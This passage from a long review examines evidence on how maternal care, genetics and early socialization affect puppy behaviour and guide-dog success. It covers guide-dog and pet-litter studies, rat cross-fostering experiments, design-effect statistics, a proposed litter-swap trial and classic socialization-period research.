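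| Finnish family dogs, 1,878 answers (Tiira and Lohi) | Owners' answers on a seven-point scale | Over 6 months | Less fear, mainly in dogs with several anxieties |
| Puppies of commercial breeding dams (*Gestational enrichment of commercial breeding dams (Canis familiaris) influences offspring behaviour*) | Amount of maternal care | As puppies | More exploration, more friendliness to a person |

Age at testing cannot explain the different results. The Beagles and the pet puppies took the same tests at the same age and reacted differently. The guide dogs and the pet puppies were more than a year apart in age, yet both were more agitated the more care they had received. The method of measurement does not explain the differences either, because results conflict even among the studies that filmed mothers.

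The most consistent result is that dogs that received more maternal care showed more interest in people. This was true of the pet litters and the commercial puppies, and also of the Swedish dogs if the researchers interpreted their component correctly. The Beagles, which had met very few people, were the exception.

### Do the programmes want different dogs?

The simplest way to reconcile the Swedish and American results is Chastant's view that attentive mothering has much the same effect everywhere, but armies and guide-dog schools want different traits. She points out that military and police dogs need drive, engagement and some aggression, whereas guide dogs need low reactivity, so high maternal care may help one programme and harm the other. She puts the harm to guide dogs at an odds ratio of 4.62 for release, which is a large effect but comes from only 21 litters.

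In the Swedish study, dogs with attentive mothers were more physically engaged and more aggressive. In the New Jersey study, they were quicker to bark or whine at a strange object. Both results could come from a general readiness to react. The Swedish army might welcome a dog that responds forcefully when a dummy appears in front of it, but a guide-dog school would release that dog from training.

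But different jobs don't explain all the guide dog results. Guide dogs with attentive mothers also did worse on the multistep problem, a weakness no programme wants. The Swedish test leader scored nothing quite like that problem, so it is unclear whether the military dogs had the same weakness. Different jobs also can't explain why attentive mothering calmed Beagle puppies but unsettled pet puppies, since neither group had a job.

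The Swedish part of the argument would be easy to check, because the army knows which of the 94 puppies it accepted. If attentive mothering suits military dogs, the puppies of high-scoring dams should have passed more often, whatever their scores on the separate traits.

### Bare kennels and busy homes

Guardini's team attribute the difference between their two groups to the puppies' surroundings. The Beagles grew up in a plain kennel with little human contact, so the arena's toys and stranger may have alarmed them. The pet puppies were used to people and a complicated environment, so they may have found the toys dull and the stranger a possible source of comfort. Guide-dog puppies, which have a playroom, volunteers and recorded thunderstorms, are closer to the pet litters, and they too became more agitated with more maternal care.

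The commercial puppies fit this pattern if their kennels were relatively bare. The Swedish puppies fit it less well. They went on car rides and walks in the woods and visited an enriched area every day from the age of six weeks, yet those that received more maternal care were more engaged and no less confident.

The evidence for the effect of surroundings is also weaker than the matching tests make it seem. One group was all Beagles, while the home group included nine kinds of dog, from Dachshunds to Weimaraners. Seven of the 12 home dams were first-time mothers, compared with two of the eight Beagles. Either difference could have changed the result. Breed and mothering are also almost impossible to separate in the home litters. For example, if Boxers are attentive mothers and Boxer puppies tend to howl for unrelated reasons, attentive care will seem to cause howling.

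Purdue University's *The importance of good maternal care for puppies* (2026) tells breeders that better care goes with fewer signs of stress and more exploration in eight-week-old puppies. The Beagles showed this pattern, but the home litters showed nearly the reverse. Guardini's team consider the home results more applicable to companion and working dogs, most of which grow up among people.

The Seeing Eye's guide-dog puppies also lost their mothers earlier, at five weeks, while the Swedish dams stayed for eight. Chastant cites research in which puppies that left their mothers at 30 to 40 days were more fearful and noisier than puppies that left at 60 days, though leaving their mothers also meant leaving their littermates. A puppy whose mother was nearly always present may find her departure at 35 days harder than one whose mother was often away. None of these studies tested that, but a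 school could by keeping some dams with their litters longer.

### An optimum between too little and too much

Bray's upside-down U could in principle reconcile the studies, because extra care would help puppies whose mothers give little and harm those whose mothers give a lot. The Finnish survey fits the side of the curve where more care helps, since its lowest categories describe mothers who abandoned their litters. Staff would have dealt with abandonment in any of the filmed populations.

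Testing the upside-down U requires placing both populations on the same scale, and the published figures do not allow that. Foyer and colleagues report that the more attentive half of their dams averaged 37.0 in the whelping box and the less attentive half 27.6, but they do not state a unit. If these are hours out of the 48 filmed, the Swedish dams were in the box for 77% and 57% of the time, so even the less attentive half matched the typical guide-dog dam at about 55%. If the upside-down U is right, more care should then have harmed the Swedish dogs at least as much as the guide dogs. If the figures are percentages, most Swedish dams were far less attentive than the guide-dog dams, and the upside-down U explains the results well. Even with the right unit, the comparison would be rough, because the American researchers filmed only by day.

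The best amount of maternal care may also differ between breeds. *Factors influencing ease of whelping and its relationship with maternal behaviour*, a study of commercial breeding dams, found that small-breed dams spent more time in contact with each puppy and nursing it than larger dams did, even after accounting for litter size. So an amount of care that is excessive for a Labrador could be normal for a Dachshund.

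The hypothesis that a moderate amount of care is best can also fit almost any result. If more care helps, the dogs were below the optimum, and if it harms, they were above it. Testing the hypothesis requires checking, within one population, whether puppies of the most and least attentive dams both do worse than those in between. Foyer's and Guardini's teams fitted straight-line models, which cannot detect this pattern. Detecting it would take far more than 22 dams, because only a few in any group are at either extreme.

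Indirect evidence supports a related idea, that mild stress early in life does some good. Tiira and Lohi found that puppies were less fearful if their mothers had moved to a breeder's home to give birth, even though owners rated those mothers as less caring. The researchers had expected the move to make the puppies more fearful, and they suggest that a little stress in the mother may have benefited her offspring. The difference in fearfulness was modest (p = 0.024), however, and breeders who bring in other people's dams may differ in many ways from those who don't. Nagasawa, Shibata and colleagues (2021), in *Basal cortisol concentrations related to maternal behavior during puppy development*, linked puppies' resting cortisol levels at five weeks to their resilience as adults, and concluded that high levels in mothers and puppies need not indicate a bad state.

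### Chance

Dams differ consistently in how they mother. Foyer's team found that a dam's scores on different days agreed closely (correlations of 0.84 to 0.97), and *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* describes stable caring styles as one way dogs resemble humans more than rats do. It is much less certain that these differences affect puppies in the ways each team reports.

Guardini's team treated their 54 Beagles and 72 pet puppies as independent, although littermates are not. With eight Beagle litters, one unusually calm family could produce much of the result. The Beagle model was also the weakest of the team's three models. The puppies' behaviour in the isolation test accounted for 35% of the variation in the care they had received, but only 19% in cross-validation, which checks how much a model depends on the particular data used to build it. For the pet puppies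 in the arena, the figures were 61% and 46%.

Foyer and colleagues used litter averages, which is more cautious, but they removed predictors one at a time until only significant ones remained. This tends to make the remaining results look more reliable than they are, especially with so few litters. Some of the conflict between these studies could therefore be due to chance, and the Beagle result is the most likely to change in a larger study.

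### Are guide dogs a special case?

The psychologist Clive Wynne told GBH that the effect might be special to guide-dog populations. He thought people should not assume it held even for other working dogs. He reasoned that guide work demands an unusual animal that is compliant, very relaxed and undisturbed by anything strange.

The pet litters are the best evidence against his view, because they included nine kinds of dog, none from a guide-dog programme, and their puppies also became more distressed with more care. Breed alone is not a good reason to treat guide dogs differently either, since nine of The Seeing Eye's 21 dams were German Shepherds, the same breed as the Swedish dogs, and Bray's team accounted for breed in their analysis. However, howling at two months is very different from failing guide training at two years. Guardini's team did not follow their puppies into adulthood, so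 nobody knows whether the ones that howled became anxious dogs.

Wynne questioned how far the result extends, but he accepted that it could be useful to guide-dog schools, which struggle to find enough suitable dogs. It may not transfer from one school to another, though. If the effect depends on when the dam leaves or how busy the nursery is, a school that keeps dams with their litters for eight weeks might find a smaller effect, or none. Research on other working dogs was already under way when Bray gave the talk described in the AKC Canine Health Foundation's *How Mothers Matter* (2019). The 60 litters planned at Canine Companions would be nearly three times as many as anyone in the table filmed. The puppies would be assistance dogs, which are similar enough to guide dogs to test whether the result holds outside The Seeing Eye.

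## Is it the mothering, or the genes that come with it?

The larger study at Canine Companions could show whether attentive mothering is associated with particular outcomes at a second school, but it could not show that the mothering causes them. In the studies that filmed mothers, each dam raised her own puppies, so litters that received different care also had different parents.

### What a dam passes on

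A dam can affect her puppies through the half of their genes she supplies, through the nine or so weeks she carries them, and through how she feeds, licks and lies with them after birth. A Labrador who is anxious by nature may pass on gene variants that make her puppies anxious, and her stress hormones may affect them before birth. She may also hover over them once they are born. A camera over the whelping pool records only the hovering, so if the puppies fail guide training, the hovering will look like the cause even if it did no harm.

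Genes could explain the result at The Seeing Eye only if the most attentive dams also tend to carry genes that make failure more likely. GBH reports one version of this explanation, in which the school breeds from its best dogs and their puppies may do well because they inherit the talent. That works only if the best dogs are also the most relaxed mothers. Nobody has tested this in dogs, although Bray and colleagues note that mothering style is correlated with measures of the mother's temperament in macaques and birds. The school's hand-picked dams also probably differ less from one another in the relevant genes than unselected dogs would, which weakens the genetic explanation somewhat.

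The main sign that temperament is involved is the cortisol Bray's team measured in the dams' saliva. Before any disturbance, a dam who scored one point higher for maternal behaviour had about 17% more cortisol, though the data fit anything from no difference to about 40% more. The team also took every sample after the birth. A dam's cortisol may have been high because she was anxious, in which case it was probably high in pregnancy too, or because nursing a litter most of the day is hard work.

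The womb matters in dogs for reasons unrelated to anxiety. Chastant reports that 26.0% of puppies were underweight at birth when the dam was overweight or obese at mating, compared with 15.5% when she was lean or of ideal weight. Underweight puppies suckle less often and for less time in their first 12 hours, so a litter with several weak puppies might change how much nursing a camera records, whatever the dam is like. It is unknown whether low birth weight affects a dog's later problem-solving. Conditions before birth can affect behaviour, though, since enriching the lives of pregnant commercial dams changed how their puppies reacted to a new object.

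The statistical adjustments by Bray's team remove only some of this confounding, because two Labradors with seven puppies each and the same number of previous litters can still differ greatly in temperament.

A genetic explanation is plausible because working dogs inherit some of the relevant traits. MacLean and Bray (2019), in *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success*, tested dogs from one working population at about 9 weeks and again at about 18 months, and attributed a substantial share of the variation between dogs to genetic differences at both ages. A later study of 375 retriever puppies, *Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs* (2021), attributed more than 40% of the variation in following a pointing finger to genetic differences. The genetic explanation also requires that the same genes influence mothering,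 which neither study shows.

### How swapping newborn rats separates care from birth

Researchers can separate parentage from care by cross-fostering, which means giving newborns to another mother. The best-known experiments come from Michael Meaney's laboratory in Montreal, which studied rat mothers that lick their pups often and nurse them with an arched back.

In 1997 Liu and colleagues watched rat mothers for the first ten days after birth and tested their offspring as adults. The more a mother had licked and groomed her pups, the less stress hormone they released under stress as adults. Offspring that had been licked and groomed more also had more glucocorticoid receptors in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and in controlling stress. These receptors detect the hormone and help to shut the response down. But as in the dog studies, each mother had raised her own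 pups, so they could have inherited their weaker stress response.

To separate the effects of mothering from those of genes, Francis and colleagues exchanged newborn rats between high-licking and low-licking mothers in 1999. On the Functional Breeding Podcast, Bray describes such experiments as moving half of a litter. Francis's team moved at most two pups in a litter of twelve, because exchanging whole litters can change how a rat mothers. They also exchanged pups between mothers of the same type, to check that the move alone did not produce the effect.

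The pups' later behaviour matched that of the mothers who raised them. Pups born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones grew up less fearful, with milder stress responses, like the high-licking mothers' own offspring. The daughters also licked their own pups about as much as their foster mothers had licked them. A style of mothering can therefore pass from one generation to the next without genetic inheritance, so resemblance between a dam and her daughters would not by itself show that mothering is genetic.

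Weaver and colleagues proposed a mechanism in 2004. Cells can attach chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA, and tags near the start of a gene often keep it switched off. Pups of low-licking mothers had more of these tags on the part of the glucocorticoid receptor gene that controls its activity in the hippocampus. The difference appeared in the first week of life, reversed when the researchers swapped pups between mothers, and lasted into adulthood. On this account, licking removes tags, the gene produces more receptors, and the adult rat recovers from stress more quickly. When the team infused a drug that loosens this kind of control into the brains of adult rats, the differences in tagging and stress response disappeared, which is good evidence that the tags are involved.

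### How far the rat results can be trusted

The swap is the strongest part of this work. Meaney's laboratory repeated it in 2000, when Liu and colleagues linked maternal care to maze learning and to the growth of connections in the hippocampus. But the newborns in that experiment were not all equally sensitive to the care they received, so what a pup brought from its birth mother may still have mattered. Independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than these repeats, because the same group carried out all of these studies.

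The mechanism is less certain than the effect on behaviour. Daniels and colleagues reported in 2009 that separating rat pups from their mothers changed their stress hormone levels but not the methyl tags on the same stretch of the receptor gene. Separation is a different treatment from low licking, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it suggests that early experience can alter stress hormones without altering those tags. On the podcast, Jessica Hekman mentions similar tags in the brains of people who died by suicide, compared with people who died in accidents. These comparisons are observational, so they can't show that early care caused the tags.

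It is also unclear which part of the mothering matters. Rat mothers that lick a lot tend to nurse with an arched back, and Bray and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure the posture on its own. Moving a pup to a high-licking mother gives it more of both. In the guide-dog mothers, the correlation between licking and vertical nursing was only 0.34, so swapping puppies between mothers could separate the effects of licking and nursing style more easily than the rat experiments did.

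Even a perfect swap at birth can't separate the effects of a newborn's genes from those of prenatal life, because the newborn has spent the whole pregnancy in its birth mother's womb. Cross-fostering can only separate the effects of care after birth, including milk, from the effects of everything before it.

In at least one mammal, ordinary differences in maternal care can change adult behaviour. This doesn't establish that mothering affects guide dogs, but it makes the idea worth testing properly in them.

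### Has anyone swapped puppies?

Bray said on the podcast that her team had not tested this, and called it an open question. dvm360 had already suggested cross-fostering to isolate the effect of genetics when the guide-dog results appeared in 2017. The Italian study of pet litters, *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs*, had also left genetic effects to future research. No experiment that swapped puppies between attentive and casual mothers seems to have appeared since.

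Guide-dog schools already foster puppies for practical reasons. The Seeing Eye moves some to another dam when a litter is too large for its mother, so its records may contain dozens of puppies that one dog bore and another raised. These puppies alone would make a poor experiment, because they all come from unusually large litters and staff may choose the sturdiest to move.

Pedigrees offer a better test, which doesn't require swapping puppies between mothers. Half-siblings share, on average, a quarter of the genes that vary between dogs, whether they have the same father or the same mother, but those with the same mother have also shared a womb and a carer. If they resemble each other more closely than puppies that share only a father, the difference measures how much the dam contributes beyond her genes. Schelling et al. studied birth weight at Guiding Eyes for the Blind, another American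 school, and suggested that estimating such maternal effects could improve the predictions schools use to choose breeding dogs. The same calculation for release from training would show whether there is any maternal effect to explain, but it could not separate the effects of the womb from those of care in the whelping pool.

### Why 98 puppies are fewer than they seem

Family resemblance also limits the evidence from the guide-dog result. Littermates have the same parents and the same nursery, so one puppy's success helps predict another's. A second puppy from the same litter therefore adds less information than an unrelated dog would, especially as littermates share one maternal score.

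Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If *m* is the average number of puppies per litter and ρ (rho) is the correlation between littermates in the outcome, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of puppies by the design effect gives the equivalent number of unrelated dogs. The 98 puppies in the outcome study came from 21 dams, or about 4.7 per litter. No estimate of ρ has been published for guide dogs, so this calculation uses an assumed value of 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 3.7 × 0.3, or about 2.1. The 98 puppies therefore provide about as much information as 47 unrelated dogs, though that number depends heavily on the assumed ρ.

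| Assumed correlation between littermates | Design effect | Effective number of dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 21 |

In the bottom row littermates always have the same fate, and the study has as many independent cases as it has litters.

In the earlier worked example, failure rates of 39% and 20% gave an odds ratio with a confidence interval from 1.0 to about 6. With a design effect of 2.1, the interval widens to about 0.7 to 9, so the near-doubling of the failure rate would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

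In their first paper, Bray and colleagues accounted for clustering with generalized estimating equations. Methods like this work well with many clusters, but with only about 20 they tend to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow unless the analyst corrects for it.

A study needs more dams, because adding puppies from the same litters would not help much. If ρ is 0.3, 21 litters can never provide more information than 70 independent dogs, however many puppies each litter contains. On the same assumption, the 240 puppies from 60 litters in the IWDBA slides would be equivalent to about 126 independent dogs, well over twice the figure for The Seeing Eye.

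### A trial that a guide-dog school could run

A school could answer the main question by swapping part of each litter. Staff would pair two dams that gave birth at about the same time and exchange a randomly chosen half of each litter, so that each dam raised some of her own puppies and some of the other dam's. They would also carry the remaining puppies out for the same few minutes and put them back, so that all the puppies were handled the same way.

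The two dams in each pair should differ in how they mother, since a swap between equally attentive dams reveals very little. In *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect*, researchers classed some mouse mothers as neglectful or nurturing from how they treated their first litters, then swapped the pups when the mothers gave birth again. A school could similarly film dams with one litter and pair them for the next. This depends on dams mothering in much the same way each time. Rodents, primates and sheep do, but nobody had established this for dogs when Bray's team published. Filming two litters from each dam would be worth doing just to test it.

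If the release rates from the worked example held, the trial would give one of two clear patterns, or a mixture of them.

| Birth mother | Mother who raised the puppy | Released if care is the cause | Released if genes or the womb are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Attentive | 39% | 39% |
| Attentive | Casual | 20% | 39% |
| Casual | Attentive | 39% | 20% |
| Casual | Casual | 20% | 20% |

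The two middle rows separate the effect of mothering from the effect of genes, but no study of working dogs has included them so far. Comparing siblings also removes much of the variation between families, which is a weakness in the existing studies but would be an advantage here.

Timing is the hardest practical problem. Puppies are born with almost no antibodies and get them from colostrum, the first milk, which according to Chastant protects them only if they drink it within about 12 hours of birth. Staff could let each puppy feed from its own mother for half a day before the exchange. The moved puppies would then get some care from their birth mother, but much less than the three weeks that researchers film. Very small puppies should stay with their birth mother, since nearly half of the deaths among underweight newborns happen in the first two days.

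The dams also need to give birth close together, which is hard for a school to schedule because dogs usually come into season only twice a year. The Seeing Eye's 500 puppies a year amount to about one litter every five days. Litters are more frequent at the British charity Guide Dogs. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* covers 1,401 of its dogs, from 201 litters born in about 13 months, or one litter every two days. Most dams there would have another litter born within a day or so of their own.

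Filming would have to track individual puppies, as the Pisa team did, which matters more in a swap than in an ordinary study. Mother dogs can recognise their own offspring, according to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, and a dam that licked her own puppies more than her foster puppies would weaken the comparison. If that happened, the researchers could use the care each puppy actually received, but this would bring back some of the confounding, because a puppy's own behaviour may affect how much attention it gets.

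The number of puppies the trial needs depends on the size of the effect. It would need about 175 independent dogs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 39% and 20%. A difference between 35% and 25% would still matter to a school, but detecting it would take about 650 dogs. Puppies raised by the same dam would also share things that her mothering score does not capture, such as her milk. If that produced a correlation of 0.1 among the seven puppies each dam raised, the trial would need about 1,040 dogs instead of 650, or roughly 150 litters. Guide Dogs had more litters than that in its 13 months, while The Seeing Eye would need over two years even if every litter took part.

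The puppies would then go to their raisers as usual, and neither the raisers nor the instructors should know which ones had been moved. Testing at eight weeks, as Canine Companions planned, would give an early indication of whether behaviour followed the birth mother or the foster mother. The main result would take longer, because the dogs that qualified in the British sample were 22 months old on average when they did. A trial that enrolled litters for two years would therefore need about four years to finish.

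The answer would change what schools do. If puppies' success depended on their birth mother, filming dams would be useful only for choosing which ones to breed from, and changing how they nurse would not help. If it depended on the foster mother, schools could extend the fostering they already do for large litters and give more puppies to suitable dams. They could also try to change what happens in the whelping pool, as experimenters have done more directly by randomly assigning puppies to different kinds of early handling.

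## What do early handling and socialization change?

Puppies that meet no people before about 14 weeks of age grow up afraid of them, and later friendly treatment seems to help little. This is the best-supported claim about early rearing in dogs, because experimenters decided which puppies met people and when. Guide-dog schools already raise puppies around people, so they need to know whether extra or earlier experience produces more guides than an ordinary upbringing does, and there is much less evidence on that question.

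### Eight litters in one-acre fields

Daniel Freedman, John King and Orville Elliot described the main experiment in *Critical period in the social development of dogs* (1961). They kept five litters of cocker spaniels and three of beagles in fenced one-acre fields, each litter with its mother, and passed food and water through openings in the fence so the puppies had no contact with people. At 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age, some puppies from each litter spent a week indoors, where a person played with and cared for them in three half-hour sessions a day, and then returned to the field. Five puppies stayed in the field throughout as controls.

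The group sizes in the table come from *Canine Socialisation*, a systematic review by McEvoy, Baqueiro Espinosa and colleagues (2022). The information on the puppies' first reactions comes from CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior* and *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016).

| Age at the week indoors | Puppies | First reaction to the person | Weeks from last contact to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
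| 2 weeks | 6 | Too immature to do much | 11 |
| 3 weeks | 6 | Pawed, climbed and mouthed at once | 10 |
| 5 weeks | 7 | Wary, but playing by the end of the first session | 8 |
| 7 weeks | 7 | Frightened for about two days | 6 |
| 9 weeks | 3 | Frightened for about three days | 4 |
| Never | 5 | None before 14 weeks | No contact |

By the end of the week indoors, all the groups except the two-week-olds were equally drawn to the person. The two-week-olds could barely see the person. Jones (2007), in *Sensory development in puppies (Canis lupus f. familiaris)*, reports that the eyes of 195 purebred puppies opened at 13 days on average.

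At 14 weeks all the puppies came indoors for two weeks of tests, with people around them every day. The controls were the only group to score significantly lower when a person handled them. They were also harder to lead on a leash than puppies that had met people at 5, 7 or 9 weeks. In the last test the researchers recorded each puppy's heart rate and muscle tension during coaxing, threats, a loud noise and a mild electric shock. The controls froze more and had higher heart rates than the puppies socialized at seven weeks.

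A sensitive period is a span of development in which an experience has a larger or longer-lasting effect than it would later. Showing one requires giving the same experience at different ages, and few dog studies have done so. Freedman's team gave every treated puppy the same ten and a half hours of company. The controls had daily contact from 14 to 16 weeks and still lagged behind, which is good evidence that contact has less effect after 14 weeks.

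The experiment is much weaker evidence about which week is best. Freedman's team thought puppies were most receptive in the seventh week and that the critical period ran from two and a half weeks to somewhere between 9 and 13 weeks. McEvoy and colleagues read the same results as favouring week nine, because the puppies handled then were the most attracted to the handler at the final tests, but they point out that there were only three of them. Those puppies' time with a person had also ended only four weeks before testing began, compared with 11 weeks for the youngest group, so they may have forgotten less.

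### Where the dates come from

The usual limits of the socialization period, 3 to 12 weeks, come mainly from the Jackson Laboratory at Bar Harbor, Maine, where J. Paul Scott and his colleagues began a long study of dogs in 1945. They wanted to know at what ages heredity affects behaviour most. Along the way, they noticed that a puppy's surroundings mattered more at some ages than at others, as Scott explained in *Critical Periods in the Development of Social Behavior in Puppies*.

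In 1950 Scott and Mary-'Vesta Marston described 17 litters from birth to 16 weeks. The puppies were timid when researchers began handling and testing them at five weeks, then grew calmer, and their heart rates fell. Since every litter started at the same age, the study could not show when the period began or ended. Scott and John Fuller later set its limits by how puppies reacted to strangers. Puppies readily approached an unfamiliar person between three and five weeks, and did so less and less after that. Scott and Fuller recommended that a puppy move to its new home at six to eight weeks and meet the conditions of its adult life before it is three or four months old. The Seeing Eye places puppies at seven or eight weeks, which roughly follows the first recommendation.

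The dates of the socialization period are less firm than the rules suggest. McEvoy and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which the period began significantly later in Cavalier King Charles Spaniels than in German Shepherds or Yorkshire Terriers, and they note that nobody has tested the timing systematically across breeds. *Refining Dog Husbandry and Care* questions whether exact limits are helpful, since animals never stop learning, but still describes puppies as particularly sensitive from 3 to 14 weeks.

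Experiments with isolated controls show that puppies need some human contact, but they cannot separate the benefit of contact from the damage done by isolation, and they do not show whether contact beyond the minimum is useful. The minimum may be small. Fuller claimed in 1967 that two 20-minute sessions a week from 3 to 12 weeks of age, six hours in all, were enough to socialize a puppy. A 1990 programme for laboratory beagles reported adequate results from less than five minutes a week. Both judged success by how the dogs reacted to an experimenter in a laboratory, where conditions are very different from those at a busy road junction.

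### Guide dogs that stayed longer in the kennel

The first study to connect socialization with guide work came from Guide Dogs for the Blind in San Rafael, California. Weiss (1997) reports that only 35 of the hundreds of dogs the school began training between 1942 and 1947 qualified. The school needed better puppies, so Clarence Pfaffenberger, a volunteer who directed its research, asked Scott for help.

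In 1959 Pfaffenberger and Scott compared dogs by how long they had stayed in the kennel after 12 weeks of age. McEvoy and colleagues give the results:

- Of the 40 dogs that went to a home at 12 weeks, about 90% passed their training.
- The 22 that left by 14 weeks did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.
- The 18 that stayed longer did much worse, and the difference was highly significant.

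If "highly significant" has its usual meaning of p < 0.01, no more than about 10 of those 18 dogs can have passed.

The dogs differed in more than their leaving date, and nothing suggests that they were randomly assigned to groups. Families may have chosen the most appealing puppies first and left the shy ones behind, in which case shyness would explain both the long stay and the failure. The 90% figure also needs care, because the dogs in the study had probably already passed a selection exam. Sports Illustrated's *A New Lead to Superdogs* (1960) describes the school's routine at about that time. Each puppy had half an hour of informal training a week from eight weeks of age, and at the end of the twelfth week a board of eight experts decided whether to keep it.

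The school was also changing its breeding by mating dogs from its highest-scoring families, sometimes brother to sister. Sports Illustrated credits the combination of testing, breeding and earlier placement in homes with raising the success rate from 20–25% to 90%, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from socialization.

The earliest group in the study left at 12 weeks, so the result supports a deadline for leaving the kennel but doesn't test the move at seven or eight weeks that schools now prefer. According to Sports Illustrated, puppies at the school met only a few kennel workers before week seven or eight. Many could still qualify, which fits Fuller's claim that a little human contact has a large effect, at least in puppies that had passed a difficult test.

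### A virus outbreak at Guiding Eyes

A larger comparison became possible half a century later, when parvovirus broke out at Guiding Eyes for the Blind in 2017. The virus can kill young puppies, so staff restricted contact to stop it spreading. Russenberger (2023), in *Critical Periods Of Socialization And Impact On Temperament Of The Dog*, follows the 268 puppies whose socialization this disrupted. The work is a set of conference slides and has not been peer reviewed.

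Before the outbreak, a kennel litter made about nine visits to a socialization room, had sessions in volunteers' homes, and went to raisers at about nine weeks. The table shows each group's outcomes. Its last column multiplies the success rate by the share of puppies raised for work, to include puppies that dropped out early.

| Group | Puppies | Raised for work | Success among those raised | Success among all |
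|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennel litters before the outbreak | 567 | 473 | 54% | 45% |
| Litters in volunteers' homes before the outbreak | 182 | 156 | 43% | 37% |
| Fewer room visits, no sessions in homes | 198 | 164 | 44% | 36% |
| Moved to a private home at 6–7 weeks | 23 | 17 | 38% | About 28% |
| Whelping kennel only | 17 | 13 | 36% | About 28% |
| Quarantined in bare pens from 7 to about 15 weeks | 30 | 15 | 60% | 30% |
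| Kennel litters after the outbreak | 899 | 768 | 43% | 37% |

The 198 puppies that had a narrower range of experience succeeded ten percentage points less often than kennel litters from before the outbreak. Russenberger attributes gaps like this to lost socialization. The puppies in the second row don't fit that explanation well. They lived from one week of age with trained volunteers who followed a daily socialization routine, but they did no better than the 198. Kennel litters born after the outbreak also had a success rate of only 43%. They had about half as many room visits as earlier litters, so reduced socialization may be the reason, but other things at the school could have changed over the same years.

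The quarantined puppies are more informative. They were raised normally for seven weeks and then spent about two months in empty pens. At seven weeks their behaviour was ordinary, with an average of 1.4 moderate or severe problems per puppy. This number usually falls with age, and in the three other groups that the outbreak disrupted it fell from between 1.7 and 1.9 to about 1. In the quarantined group it rose slightly, to 1.5. These dogs scored far above average for fear of new situations and of other dogs, and furthest above average for slow recovery from stress. Their fear of strangers was only modestly above average. One explanation is that they had already met plenty of people by seven weeks but had not yet seen much of the world.

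Chastant identifies pregnancy and the first two months of life as the most critical window, but she derives this by converting the first 1,000 days of human life into dog years with an ageing formula. Some dogs developed problems after a normal first seven weeks, which suggests that schools should remain careful about rearing from week eight.

### Adding experience to a normal upbringing

In the trial most relevant to guide-dog schools, Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Hartmann (2017) studied 34 puppies from six litters of retrievers bred as guide dogs. About half of each litter received extra socialization five days a week until six weeks of age. Their littermates had only the standard routine, which *Optimising Puppy Socialisation* describes as offering rather little stimulation.

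According to dvm360, people spent five minutes a day with each treated puppy in the first week, rising to about 15. That is roughly five hours over six weeks. They stroked and brushed the puppies, put them on outdoor surfaces, rang a phone near them and gave them problem-solving tasks.

At six weeks the treated puppies did better on an eight-part test, with some parts involving a person and others objects or sounds. At eight months the volunteers raising the dogs filled in a questionnaire, and the treated dogs scored better for separation-related behaviour, distraction, general anxiety and sensitivity to touch. Bray and colleagues list the last three among the traits that predicted qualification in the British study of 1,401 guide dogs. The programme therefore improved traits linked to qualification, but the trial did not establish whether more of the treated puppies became guides.

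The table lists this experiment alongside several others that McEvoy and colleagues review. The group sizes for the guide-dog trial come from their review and total 33 puppies, one fewer than the 34 reported elsewhere.

| Added experience | Treated / control | Age at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide-dog programme, first 6 weeks | 19 / 14 | 6 weeks and 8 months | Better test scores, then less anxiety and distraction |
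| Handling, light, sound, water and air jets, birth to 5 weeks | 8 / 8 | 5 weeks | More exploration, more sociable, quicker to get round a barrier, hyperactive |
| Socialization programme for Jindos, a Korean breed | 6 / 6 | 9 weeks | More playful with new things and a dog |
| Video and sound of household objects, weeks 3–5 | 15 / 13 | 8 weeks | Less fear of the real objects |
| Radio for 20 minutes, three times a day | 19 / 18 | 7 weeks | Better after a sudden noise, no difference in two other noise tests |
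| Weekly classes for four weeks, puppies of 6–17 weeks | 47 in four treatments / 11 | During and after classes | Better response to commands, little else |
| Five weeks of extra classes for young guide dogs | 20 and 20 / 20 | End of guide training | No effect on qualification |

The handling experiment in the second row comes from Fox and Stelzner's *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog* (1966). Its results look good for a pet but less so for a guide dog, because hyperactivity is one of the C-BARQ traits that Bray and colleagues link with release from guide and service dog programmes. The handled puppies also had much higher heart rates than the controls at five weeks. McEvoy and colleagues call this consistent with Scott and Marston's results, although in that study a falling heart rate was the sign that puppies were becoming less stressed. Stimulation this intense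 may make dogs lively rather than calm.

Of these experiments, only the one on classes, in the last row, used qualification as its outcome. Batt and colleagues (2008) randomly allocated 60 young Labradors and golden retrievers in an Australian guide-dog programme to training classes, socialization classes or neither. Success rates did not differ. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that the dogs already had as much socialization as they could benefit from. That may be right, but with 20 dogs per group the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in success from 50% to 90%, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement. The dogs were also juveniles, past the age at which extra socialization should matter most.

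More exposure is not always better. In a 2016 owner survey that McEvoy and colleagues discuss, each additional week that owners waited before taking a puppy out in public was associated with lower odds of aggression towards unfamiliar dogs in adulthood. This is weak evidence, because owners of nervous puppies might have behaved differently from the start. Still, outings can include bad experiences, such as meeting a hostile dog, and a school that only counts outings would record these as socialization.

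### What comparing littermates achieves

In the mothering studies, the effects of a dam's care are hard to separate from those of genes and the womb. The guide-dog trial avoids this problem because it compared littermates, which have the same parents and grew in the same womb, and the experimenters rather than the dam chose which puppies got the extra sessions. Differences between families therefore cannot explain the result.

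Splitting litters also makes each puppy more informative. Resemblance between littermates cut the mothering study's 98 puppies to the equivalent of about 47 unrelated dogs, but in a split litter whatever the littermates share cancels out of the comparison, so resemblance helps. If *N* is the number of puppies, half of them treated in each litter, and ρ is again the correlation between littermates, then

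effective number = *N* / (1 − ρ)

Assuming the same ρ of 0.3, the 34 puppies provide as much information as about 49 unrelated dogs (34 / 0.7). This is slightly more than the mothering study provides, although the trial is a third of the size.

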